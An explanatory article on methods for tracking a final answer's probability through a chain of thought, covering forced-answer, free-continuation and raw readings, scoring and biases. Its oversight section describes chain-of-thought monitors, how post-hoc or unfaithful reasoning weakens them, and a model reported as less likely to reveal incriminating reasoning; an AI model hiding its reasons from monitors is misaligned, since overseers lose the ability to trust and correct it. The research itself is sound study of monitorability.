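# Tracking a Final Answer's Probability Through a Chain of Thought to Find When the Model Commits

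## Chains of thought, next-token probabilities and the question of when an answer is fixed

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. People read it to learn how a model arrived at its answer, but the order of the words does not show when the answer became fixed. Several answers may have remained possible until the last line, or one may have been nearly certain from the start. Researchers try to find when the answer became fixed by measuring how probable the final answer is at successive points in the reasoning.

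*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model answered a multiple-choice question about light and sound in six sentences. It began by stating that both are energy that travels in waves, that sound needs matter while light can cross a vacuum, that light is electromagnetic and sound is not, and that light is much faster. The fifth sentence concluded that the only similarity is that both are waves, and the sixth gave choice (C). C may have become the answer at the fifth sentence, which draws the comparison together, or at the first, which already mentions waves. It is also possible that C was nearly certain before the model wrote anything and that the six sentences did not affect the answer. The same question arises with newer models, which may write pages on such a problem and go through the options one by one.

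### How a model turns text into probabilities

Models handle text as tokens: short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of many thousands of them. Given all the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. A higher logit means a likelier next token. The softmax formula turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

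p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose only the letters A, B, C and D were possible, with logits 1, 2, 4 and 0.5. The exponentials are about 2.7, 7.4, 54.6 and 1.6, which sum to 66.4, so C gets a probability of 0.82 and B gets 0.11. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. C's logit is 2 higher than B's, so C is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable.

The program then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) writes the whole process as a product:

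p(chain, answer | question) = p(chain | question) × p(answer | question, chain)

Each factor on the right is a product of single-token probabilities. When tokens are sampled at random, the same question can yield a different chain on every run. A claim about when C became fixed therefore applies to only one chain, since another run might settle on C later or end in B.

The model assigns the letter C some probability at every point in the text. In the middle of a sentence about vacuums, that probability is tiny whatever the final answer will be, so researchers usually cut the chain there and add a phrase that prompts the model to answer immediately.

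A language model turns text into logits through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical large model. Each token enters as a long list of numbers, and every layer adjusts that list, drawing on the lists at earlier positions. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and the final layer's activations yield the logits. The model processes the question in the same way, so it has done a good deal of computation before it writes the first word of reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) examined the activations at the colon after "Let's think step by step", just before the reasoning begins, and on most of their tasks could predict the final answer from them.

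Each pass through a model's layers performs a fixed amount of computation. If a problem needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in later passes, which is one reason a chain of thought can help. The written chain also lets researchers take measurements partway through. In a standard model, the text alone determines the activations at earlier positions, so feeding the question and the first half of the chain back in restores the model's state at the halfway point. This would fail for a model that carried unwritten internal states from one step to the next. Research prototypes of such models exist, but Davies and Bearman found no confirmed use of one in a frontier model (*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2026).

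Reasoning models are models trained further, typically by rewarding correct final answers, to produce long chains of thought by default. They write the chain between a start-of-thinking marker and an end-of-thinking marker, then reply to the user. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, treat the text between the markers as the chain. Users of commercial products may see only a summary of it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, treat the summary as a different kind of evidence, since a provider that condenses the text may drop hedges and reversals and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Researchers can't compute a commitment time from a summary, because they need the original tokens and the model that produced them. This is why much of the research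 uses models with public weights.

### Whether the text produces the answer

On one simple view, the model computes its answer in the text it writes. Lanham and colleagues give an example that fits this view, in which changing a written number changed the model's choice. In an algebra question, 30% of a fictional population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model must find the share of the whole population that owns at least four. The model wrote that 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 and chose (D), 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in one sentence of its reasoning and let it continue. It arrived at 6%, which was not an option, and chose (C), 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% was still listed and slightly nearer to 6%.

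In post-hoc reasoning, by contrast, the question alone fixes the answer, and the model then writes text that leads up to it without affecting it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a likely instance from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A classifier applied to the model's activations gave answer B a probability of over 90% directly after the question. The model still went through all four options three times in its text, and the probability did not change.

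Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, represented these possibilities as causal diagrams. In a "causal chain", the question affects the written working, which affects the answer. In a "common cause" diagram, the question affects the working and the answer separately. In a mixed case, "full connection", the question and the working both affect the answer. To tell the cases apart, they changed one thing at a time and held the rest constant. They either scrambled the numbers in the working or left it alone and inserted a remark such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong number.

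GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, fitted all three diagrams, depending on the kind of arithmetic. On word problems, scrambled working cut its accuracy from 74% to 2%, while the wrong suggestion made no difference. On the addition of long numbers, scrambled working cut accuracy only from 78% to 76%, but the wrong suggestion cut it to 23%. On multiplication, both reduced accuracy. Scrambled working cut it from 45% to zero, and a wrong suggestion cut it from 64% to 49% even when the researchers supplied flawless working.

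Whether the text matters therefore depends on both the model and the task. Training seems to affect it too. A follow-up by Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), *Correlation or Causation*, tested five ordinary and five reasoning models on six tasks each. The causal chain fitted 63% of the pairings for reasoning models and 30% for ordinary ones. These labels rest on tests of statistical significance and can overstate the text's influence. DeepSeek-R1 counts as a causal chain on a set of logic questions where scrambling its written steps lowered accuracy only from 81% to 74%. The researchers had left the long thinking passage before those steps intact, and the answer may have come from there. Fu and colleagues expect real behavior to be "a mixture of reasoning and explaining", which is the sensible default assumption for a single chain.

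### Committed, correct and faithful

A model commits to C at the point after which C remains its preferred answer for the rest of the chain. "Commits" describes a pattern in the probabilities and doesn't imply that the model decides anything. Committing to the correct answer also differs from being able to give it, because a model can have the right answer early and lose it again. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) separately examines whether a model can give the correct result when stopped at a given point and whether the result then stays correct at every later point.

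A model can also commit to a wrong answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) took questions about images that the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly and scored the options at the start, the end and each quarter of the reasoning. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint and stayed ahead. In the scores that the study plots, the reasoning moved the model away from the correct option, which was narrowly ahead at 0.285 before the reasoning began but fell behind within the first quarter and stayed behind.

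*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) therefore distinguishes the true answer, the answer the model eventually gives, and the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers at a given point in the chain. Finding a commitment time requires only the last two, so researchers don't need to know the true answer. They let the model finish, note its answer, and go back through the chain to find when the model's probabilities settled on it.

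Lanham and colleagues adopt an existing definition of faithful reasoning as reasoning that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They warn against inferring that text is faithful because the model commits late, or unfaithful because it commits early. A model might settle on the sum of 17 and 25 immediately and then accurately write down the steps it used. Text can also influence the answer but omit the main reason for it.

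Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted hints in questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favored a certain option, and examined the cases where the model switched to that option. They counted a chain as unfaithful if it did not acknowledge that the hint had influenced the answer. In a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, unfaithful chains often raised the probability of the hinted answer step by step. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, that probability was high from the beginning and stayed roughly level, even when the text openly credited the hint. The test covers only one kind of unfaithfulness, the omission of a known influence, but it shows that commitment time cannot serve as a faithfulness score.

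### The 2023 experiment

The practice of cutting chains short to study them goes back largely to Lanham and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. They sampled 100 chains of thought from a 175-billion-parameter model for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. The chains averaged four sentences. The researchers removed each chain entirely, then cut it off after each sentence in turn, and each time asked the model for its most likely answer. They compared these answers with the one the model gave after the complete chain.

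The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on two sets of grade-school science questions and a third set at elementary level, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a collection of algebra problems. On AQuA, answers given partway through the chain seldom matched the final one until the last two sentences. The researchers summarized each test by plotting the share of matching answers against the fraction of the chain the model had seen, then measuring the area above the line. This area would be 0 if cutting the chain short never changed an answer. It ranged from 0.02 on the easiest science questions to 0.44 on AQuA.

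How much the reasoning changed answers was only weakly linked to how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the chain of thought added about one percentage point of accuracy, yet the area was the second largest, at 0.26, so many answers changed with little net gain. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. A plausible explanation is that the larger model could already answer many of the questions without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues say a key limitation is that they had no independent view of the model's internal process.

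Comparing answers also hides a good deal. Suppose that C leads with a probability of 0.35 after one sentence and 0.99 after four. The answer is C both times, and the comparison registers no change although the reasoning has removed nearly all the doubt. The 2023 team did collect probabilities for each option, but their truncation results count matching answers. Later researchers put the probability itself at the center. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compute the softmax probability of the final answer after every step, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) does something similar at each sentence. *LIFT* (2025) restates the truncation test in these terms, as the loss of log-probability when step i and everything after it disappear:

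s_i = log p(answer | question, whole chain) − log p(answer | question, steps 1 to i−1)

In the example, where the final probability is 0.99, removing everything after the first sentence lowers the answer's log probability by ln(0.99/0.35), or about 1.04. Comparing only the answers would give a difference of zero.

### Why the timing matters for oversight

Developers use chains of thought to supervise their models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one language model inspects another's reasoning and flags suspicious passages. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists such monitoring, which covers everything the model writes and does, among the company's internal safeguards.

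A monitor of this kind is most useful if the reasons for an answer or an action pass through the text. If the outcome was fixed before the text began, a clean-looking chain is weak evidence that the reasons were clean. Davies and Bearman list this among the ways reasoning text can mislead the people who rely on it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites some direct support, a benchmark on which monitoring worked less well when a planted hint acted mainly on the final response than when an added condition also shaped the reasoning. A monitor can also misjudge text that contains everything it needs, so timing alone does not determine whether monitoring works. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three language models the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference solution for a set of security problems. The panel's verdicts were exactly right in 42% of cases, compared with the 53% it would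 have scored by always voting "correct".

The newest models make this concern more pressing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. According to Davies and Bearman, the company also says that the set of tasks Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". On any of those tasks, the answer could be fixed before the visible reasoning starts, and a reader of the finished text could not reliably tell. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders access to raw chains of thought. Those outsiders would also need to restart the model from the middle of a chain, or at least see the probabilities it assigned there, to find out when the answer was fixed.

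## Three ways to read an answer's probability partway through the reasoning

Suppose a model's chain of thought ends in answer C. "The probability of C after the second sentence" could mean the chance that C is the next token, the chance that the model would give C if it had to answer at once, or the chance that it will end with C if it continues reasoning. These numbers can differ by a factor of several thousand for the same text, so a probability curve means little unless readers know which one it plots.

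Let x be the question, s_1 to s_n the steps of the chain, and a the candidate answer, usually the one the full chain ended in. The prefix c_i is the question plus the first i steps, so c_0 is the question alone.

### The next token in the running text

The raw next-token probability involves no added text:

raw_t(a) = p(next token = a | x, first t tokens of the chain)

It costs almost nothing. The model computes it anyway while generating, and a single pass over a saved chain recovers it at every position.

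The trouble is grammar. After "the capital of", the next token will be the name of a country or a region, so C is near zero there however sure the model is of it. Most positions in a chain are like this, because the sentence needs a verb, a comma or a number. The raw probability mixes several things:

raw(a) = p(answer comes here) × p(a | answer comes here) + p(a comes here for another reason)

Suppose the chance that an answer comes next at a given point in mid-sentence is 0.0001. If we ignore the last term, the raw probability of C is 0.000098 when the model strongly favors C, at 0.98, and 0.00004 when it only leans toward C, at 0.40. Both look like zero on a plot. A logarithmic scale does not fix this, because the chance that an answer comes next can change a thousandfold from one token to the next, which hides a 2.5-fold difference. A flat, low raw curve is therefore not evidence for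 or against commitment.

The last term in the formula produces spikes. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) includes a chain of thought in which the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had to find the densest of four planets. The question called the planets a, b, c and d but listed them in a different order under the answer letters A to D. The model picked planet c, then copied out the key to find the matching letter: A for d, B for a, C for b, D for c. After three entries in such a list, D is almost certain to come next, whatever the model's answer about the planets. Each letter would get its own spike in turn. Dividing by the total for all the options, a correction covered in the next section, does not remove this problem. The letter A can also spike at the start of a sentence, because many English sentences begin with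 "A".

Researchers have plotted raw probabilities along chains of thought, but for other purposes. Yang, Zhao and Li (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, recorded the probability of each token that several small open models wrote. On grade-school math problems, it averaged about 0.85 with a chain of thought and 0.95 without one. With a chain, the probability fluctuated, mostly at punctuation, articles and conjunctions, where several words would do equally well, and it steadied once the model reached "the answer is". Because the plot follows a different token at every position, it shows how much choice the model had in its wording but cannot show when one particular answer became likely. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) examines only the end of the chain, the phrase "answer is ...", and concludes that a chain of thought makes the model more confident in its closing words.

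Yang and colleagues found that on algebra questions with five options, the five most probable tokens at the answer position were the five option letters. The raw probability is informative at that one position, and forced answering lets a researcher create such a position at any point in the reasoning.

### Making the model answer early

The forced-answer probability is the probability of a after the researcher cuts the chain and adds an answer suffix:

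forced_i(a) = p(next token = a | x, s_1, ..., s_i, suffix)

*Reasoning Theater* describes it as what the model would answer "if made to answer right now". Ballon and colleagues applied the method to five open-weight reasoning models, and their procedure is typical:

1. Generate the full chain and note the final answer. Their instructions told the model to reply with a single letter, so that the answer is one token.
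2. Cut the chain into steps. They cut it by length, at every tenth of its tokens.
3. Build a separate prompt for each prefix, with the original question, the reasoning so far, the end-of-thinking marker and the suffix. For the Qwen3 models, they inserted a sentence about the user's limited time, ending "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now", just before the marker. The gpt-oss models write their reasoning and their reply in separate channels, so there they closed the first and opened the second.
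4. Run the model on each prompt for one token. Record the probability of every option, and also how much probability falls on tokens that are not options.

Models without thinking markers need only the suffix. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, use "Final Answer:".

The suffix has to stay the same for every prefix. Some wordings may favor certain letters, so changing the wording partway through the chain could look like a change in the model's answer. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), which alters passages of a chain and measures the effect on the answer's likelihood, keeps the added text the same for this reason. Ballon and colleagues repeated their Qwen3 measurements with only the end-of-thinking marker instead of the longer suffix, and the curves kept their general shape.

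A chain of n steps needs n + 1 runs because the first reading comes before any reasoning. Ballon and colleagues took this step-zero baseline by giving the models an empty thinking section and asking for the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, the models were right 31% to 42% of the time at step zero and 49% to 73% of the time after the full chain. Random guessing would score 25%, so the question alone moves the probabilities. Yu and colleagues skip the baseline and take n readings for n steps. This works for their purpose of predicting whether an answer is correct, but a study of commitment needs the baseline. Without it, if the reading after the first sentence is 0.9, nobody can tell whether the question or the sentence produced that value.

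The reading after step n is a useful check because it should match the answer the model gave, but it can be wrong. Qwen3-8B put mathematical "box" formatting in 27% of its chains, which pushed the forced answer toward A. Its measured accuracy fell between the 90% mark and the end of the chain, although the earlier readings were sound.

Ballon and colleagues tested whether the forced reading responds to the reasoning or just to a longer prompt by replacing the chain with other text of equal length. Real chains raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points over the baseline. Random tokens changed it by about four points at most, in either direction. Reasoning from a different question did anything from lowering accuracy by 18 points to raising it by 3, and the chain's own tokens in scrambled order raised it by 0.3 to 11 points. Most of the movement in a forced curve therefore comes from the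 text's relevance to the question.

*Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought*, a report of experiments on the Alignment Forum, points out that interrupting the chain to force an answer takes the model far from the state it was in when it wrote the chain. On this view, the forced reading shows what the partial text implies about the answer, which may differ from anything the model computed while writing.

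A jump in the curve is similarly limited as evidence. Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, hoped that measuring beliefs along the chain could reveal which parts influence the final answer and which are made up to sound plausible. If forced_4 is much higher than forced_3, adding the fourth sentence raised the probability of an immediate answer of C. But without that sentence, the model might have written something equivalent next and ended in C anyway. *Chain-of-Probe* tracks changes in confidence during reasoning and concludes that the chain appears unnecessary in a significant number of cases, depending on how few steps the task requires. Such readings can support the claim that the model had the answer available early, but they can't establish that the later text had no effect.

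### What the readings cost and how closely to space them

If a chain of 5,000 tokens is split into 100 equal paragraphs, the 101 prompts contain about 250,000 tokens of reasoning in total, nearly all of it repeated. The activations for the shared text are the same each time, so a program can store the intermediate results for the whole chain once, in a key-value cache, and process only the suffix at each cut. With a suffix of 20 tokens, that comes to 2,020 suffix tokens.

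Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, used only the end-of-thinking marker as the suffix and measured the entropy of the next token, which is low when the model strongly favors one token and high when the probability is spread over many. Each reading took roughly as much compute as generating one extra token, and under 0.1 seconds even with 8,000 tokens of context. Entropy readings taken inside the reasoning, without the marker, were much noisier and had no clear relation to accuracy, as one would expect if they depend mostly on grammar.

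Answers longer than one token can require a version of forced answering that takes more compute. After every paragraph of reasoning, Wang and colleagues made the model write out 128 complete answers, without letting it resume its reasoning first, and counted how many were correct. Generating the reasoning and the answers took more than 20,000 GPU hours.

When a provider withholds token probabilities, Wang and colleagues have a small open model read the larger model's text, and they use the small model's probabilities instead. This worked for deciding when to stop Claude 3.7's reasoning, but it is a poor way to find when the larger model commits to an answer, because it measures how the small model would respond to the text.

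The spacing of the cuts limits how much detail a curve can show. If the probability is 0.4 at one cut and 0.95 at the next, the curve doesn't show where in between it rose. If the probability rises and falls back between two cuts, the curve misses the change entirely. Cutting a 5,000-token chain at every tenth of its length leaves gaps of 500 tokens, enough for the model to try an approach and drop it.

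With closer spacing, many cuts fall in the middle of a sentence or even a number. In the planet example, the 10% mark fell inside the number 5.5, so the model had to answer after "density approx 5". Cutting at sentence ends avoids this, and paragraph ends are usually enough for long chains. Wang and colleagues took a reading at every paragraph break, and tried every 100 tokens as well. They also marked by hand the places where one chain offered an answer, and the readings there fell more steadily than the full series.

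Yu and colleagues instead tell the model to write each small logical step on its own line. This lets them cut the chain cleanly between steps, but the instruction also influences the reasoning, and the chains usually have fewer than ten steps.

Readings at every token are still useful when the exact word matters. *Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought* reports such readings from probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from activations. On simple arithmetic questions, the probes stayed near an even split for most of the chain, then peaked when the model wrote the computed result and again at "The answer is". The author interprets this as the probes reading off the answer while the model writes it, rather than predicting it. With only one reading per sentence, it would be hard to tell reading off from predicting.

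### Letting the model carry on

For the free-continuation probability, the researcher cuts the chain, adds nothing and lets the model finish many times from the same point. If y_k is the answer at the end of continuation k, then

free_i(a) = P(final answer = a | c_i) ≈ (number of continuations with y_k = a) / N

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, sample N = 128 continuations. They mostly track the probability of the correct answer, which they call "potential". The relevant measure for commitment is "stability", which tracks whichever answer the original chain reached. An estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04 with 128 continuations and 0.16 with ten, the number that *Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought* uses at each sentence. With only ten, small movements in a single curve can't be distinguished from sampling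 noise.

The result also depends on the sampling temperature and length limit. A lower temperature makes likely tokens even likelier, which generally makes continuations more alike. Bachmann and colleagues cap the prefix and continuation together at about 32,000 tokens, because a fresh allowance at each cut would give later prefixes more total tokens for reasoning, which could itself raise the curve.

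They estimate that the method generates about N × (number of cuts) × T/2 tokens in total, where T is the length of a full chain, since the average cut leaves half the chain to regenerate. For a 10,000-token chain with 15 cuts and N = 128, that is 9.6 million tokens. Caching avoids reprocessing the prefix, but the model must still generate every continuation. The method's advantage is that it requires only the ability to restart the model from a given text, not access to probabilities.

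In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) restarted GPT-3.5 at every token of its reasoning. At each position they also tried other plausible next tokens, and they sampled 30 continuations for each. One chain took about a million tokens, which cost $2 at the time. In one example, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth and other clues. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common until the 34th token, where the model wrote the name Mia Sara. After that, almost every continuation ended in Mia Sara. Restarting only once per sentence would have shown that the change happened in the first step of the reasoning, but not that it happened at the name.

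Bachmann and colleagues prove that, across chains that end in the correct answer, the average free-continuation probability of that answer never falls from one token to the next. Their proof does not depend on the answer being correct, so it covers any answer that a researcher picks because the chain ended in it. For example, if a model chooses C or D with equal probability at its tenth token, every chain that ends in C shows a rise from 0.5 to 1 there, while the average probability of C over all chains stays at 0.5. Selecting chains by their final answer therefore builds in some upward slope, and the informative part is when the rise comes and how steep it is.

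The answer's probability changes far less steadily within a single chain. On a set of competition math problems, it dropped by more than ten percentage points between neighboring cuts at least once in 55% to 85% of correct chains, depending on the model.

The free-continuation probability can also be high before the model can give the answer directly. Bachmann and colleagues note that a model may do a long multiplication reliably and still need to write it out. The probability is then high before the multiplication and hardly changes during it.

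### One chain measured three ways

Here is an invented case. A train leaves at 14:35 and the trip takes 2 hours and 50 minutes. When does it arrive? The options are (A) 16:25, (B) 17:15, (C) 17:25 and (D) 17:35. The model writes three sentences and then answers C:

1. Two hours after 14:35 is 16:35.
2. That is already past option A, so the answer is B, C or D.
3. Another 50 minutes gives 17:25.

The readings for C might look like this, with 100 continuations for each free reading:

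| Point in the chain | Raw | Forced | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.0001 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| After sentence 1 | 0.0001 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Inside sentence 2, after "the answer is B," | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| After sentence 2 | 0.0001 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| After sentence 3 | 0.0002 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The raw probability stays flat and low at the sentence ends. It spikes once, in the middle of a list where C naturally follows B, before the model has added the 50 minutes. It would become high again only in the reply, where the model states its answer.

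The forced curve starts at 0.40, rises a little when the second sentence eliminates A, and jumps when the third gives the time. The dip to 0.31 is an artifact of cutting the text mid-sentence, just after it names B, and then adding the suffix that forces an answer. The dip would not appear if the text were cut only at sentence ends.

The free curve is high throughout, and its increase from 0.94 to 0.97 is within the sampling error for 100 continuations. After the first sentence, the free curve is at 0.97 and the forced curve is at 0.46, because the model can write out the remaining addition in a continuation but not in a forced answer. *Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought* found a gap in the same direction on real arithmetic questions.

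C's probability rises above 0.9 and stays there from the end of the third sentence on the forced curve, but from before the first sentence on the free curve. Both can be right about this chain, because the run was very likely to end in C from the start, even though the model still had to work out the arrival time during its reasoning.

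## Scoring a candidate answer from token probabilities

Forcing an answer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To plot a curve, a researcher has to turn these probabilities into one number for one answer. Two common methods for doing this can give very different numbers, even when the answer is a single letter.

### Option letters and the rest of the vocabulary

Suppose that after the answer suffix, a model gives A a probability of 0.02, B 0.06, C 0.10 and D 0.02. The letters add up to 0.20, so 80% of the probability lies on tokens that are not answers, such as "The" or an opening bracket. Out of the whole vocabulary, C has a probability of 0.10. Out of the four letters alone, its normalized share is

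0.10 / (0.02 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.02) = 0.50

Yu and colleagues compute this share at every step by applying the softmax formula to only the option letters' logits. Normalizing does not change the ratios between options, so C is 1.67 times as probable as B either way. It does change C's log-odds, from −2.2 for the whole-vocabulary probability to 0 for the share.

The share is usually the better choice for a commitment curve. If C has 0.10 out of a total of 0.20 at one cut and 0.49 out of 0.98 at the next, its share stays at 0.50, but its whole-vocabulary probability rises almost fivefold only because the option letters together became more likely. However, using the share assumes that the 80% on other tokens at the first cut would split among the options in the same proportions. If most of that 80% were on tokens that begin sentences like "The answer is B", the model would usually answer B,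 even though C leads among the letters. Researchers should therefore report the total probability on the options at every cut, and distrust the share where that total is low.

The suffix strongly affects the total. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, checked how often a model's most probable first token was an option letter. On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, Llama-3.1-8B met this condition on 9.5% of questions with no prefilled text, and on 99.3% when its reply began "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The same text raised Phi-4-14B's figure only from 10.7% to 41.2%, so a suffix needs testing on each model.

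Even when the most probable token is a letter, it may not be the answer the model then writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that Llama2-7b-Chat's most probable letter differed from its written answer in 51.4% of cases. The mismatch varies between models. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that scoring the written answer instead of the first token raised accuracy on MMLU by about 20 percentage points for one 7-billion-parameter model and by less than half a point for another. Including a letter in the prompt's wording can widen the mismatch. When the prompt gave "Answer: C" as a sample of the format, Llama2-70b-Chat's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

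A simple check is to let the model write a little more after the suffix and read the result. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* does this at every cut, with a limit of 64 tokens, and uses a program that recognizes 3/2 and 1.5 as the same answer.

The letter may correspond to two tokens, "C" and "C" with a space before it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) scored 15 models on MMLU both ways. Llama 3.1 8B got 61.5% of questions right by the bare letter and 63.9% by the letter with its space. After a chain of thought, the gap shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant. The version with the space still gave probabilities that better matched how often the model was right. A researcher can also add the two tokens' probabilities together, because they are alternatives at the same position.

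Some commercial services return only the 20 most probable tokens, so an answer option may be missing from the list. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) divides the leftover probability equally among the missing options, but gives none of them more than the least probable option on the list. For a commitment curve, this assumption matters most early in the chain, when the eventual answer may well be one of the missing options. It is safer to plot the probability of the last listed token there as an upper bound, since no missing token can be more probable.

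Temperature also changes the numbers. It divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax:

p_T(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

In the example, C's share of 0.50 becomes 0.59 at T = 0.7 and approaches 1 as T approaches 0. A curve drawn at a low temperature therefore makes the model look more committed than the same readings at T = 1. *JET* (Ding, 2026), a system for choosing among fixed answers, scores candidates without rescaling, which is a sensible convention for curves too. The chain can be sampled at a different temperature, as in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, which uses 0.7.

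### Answers of several tokens

Many answers are numbers, names or formulas that take several tokens. The probability of the whole answer y is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed with the earlier ones in place, so the logarithms add up:

S(y) = log p(y_1 | prefix) + log p(y_2 | prefix, y_1) + ... + log p(y_m | prefix, y_1, ..., y_(m−1))

Here the prefix includes the answer suffix, if there is one. Longer answers tend to score lower because each extra token multiplies the result by a number no greater than 1. If every token has probability 0.9, a ten-token answer scores about 0.35, compared with 0.9 for a one-token answer. The lower score is correct because the model is less likely to write exactly those ten tokens.

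Some methods, including CoVo, which Yu and colleagues adapt, correct for length by dividing S(y) by the number of tokens. Suppose a model can answer "Peru", one token with a probability of 0.50, or "Papua New Guinea", whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.30, 0.99 and 0.99. The model would write "Peru" 50% of the time and "Papua New Guinea" 29% of the time. But the per-token average, turned back into a probability, is 0.50 for "Peru" and 0.66 for "Papua New Guinea", because the last two tokens are highly predictable once the first is written. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* uses the plain sum for this reason. If a researcher follows only one answer along the chain, averaging just rescales the logarithm, so the rises and falls stay in the same places but become smaller.

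Scoring only the first token saves work but fails when two answers begin alike. Depending on the vocabulary, 12 and 120 may share a first token, and its probability then covers both answers. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* describes a competition math problem where the final answer was 49 and its first token was 4. At earlier cuts, the model's forced answers included 420 and 406, so a high probability for the 4 was no evidence that the model had committed to 49.

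Such collisions affected about 9% of chains on average, and the researchers discarded those chains. The rate was near zero on multiple-choice science questions and 11% to 12% on a general set of math problems. It reached 57% for Gemma 4 26B on competition problems. That model often wrote sums such as 21+56−7=70 as its answer, and these sums began with the same token as an intermediate guess. Discarding chains at that rate leaves an unrepresentative sample. Scoring the complete answer keeps these chains, but only if the score includes whatever ends the answer, such as a closing bracket or a line break. Otherwise, the probability of "12" includes every longer answer that starts with it.

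### Several wordings of one answer

A model can express one answer as "yes", "Yes" or "affirmative". Scoring only one wording understates the answer, and if the model's preferred wording changes partway through the chain, the curve will fall although the answer has not changed. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* adds the probabilities of all the wordings on a fixed list. If Σ(a) is the list for answer a, the answer's score is

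S(a) = log Σ_(y in Σ(a)) exp S(y)

and its share among the possible answers is

P(a) = exp S(a) / Σ_b exp S(b)

With only two possible answers, a single number contains all of this information:

δ = S(yes) − S(no), and P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−δ))

This δ is the log-odds of "yes". If "yes" has a probability of 0.20, "Yes" 0.10 and "no" 0.15, the totals for the two answers are 0.30 and 0.15. Then δ = ln 2, or about 0.69, and the share of "yes" is 0.67. Leaving out "Yes" would lower that share to 0.57. The wordings counted for an answer must be mutually exclusive. For example, the probability of "yes" already includes the probability of "yes, it is", so adding the two would count the longer wording twice.

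The result also depends on the text around the words. When the same researchers compared bare labels with complete answer lines, the two versions of δ correlated at 0.99 or higher in all four conditions. In one condition, however, the leading answer differed at 11% of positions, so the two versions may give different commitment times.

Ding does not add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer, and points out that adding or duplicating a candidate changes every candidate's share. For example, two candidates with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 have shares of 0.75 and 0.25. If the second is listed twice, the first candidate's share drops to 0.60. The list of answers and wordings should therefore be the same at every cut.

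### Preferences for letters and positions

Models can favor an option for reasons unrelated to its content. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes token-level bias, a preference for a label such as "A", from positional bias, a preference for a place in the list. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, measured these preferences by hiding the question and showing only the four options, using items from Ukraine's exam for appellate judges. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose D 42% of the time, while GPT-5.6 spread its choices almost evenly. When Ovcharov put the correct option in each of the four places, Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 12% in the first to 65% in the last. Sonnet avoided the first place about as much when Cyrillic letters or digits replaced the Latin letters, so this bias was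 mainly positional.

The effect is smaller but persists when the model sees the question. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) shuffled lists of 20 options and found that 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's changed. Rearranging only the options that the models had practically ruled out still changed 15.3% and 6.0%. Shuffling changed more answers when a model was less sure of its first choice. This bias therefore probably affects the early part of a curve most, before the reasoning has narrowed the options.

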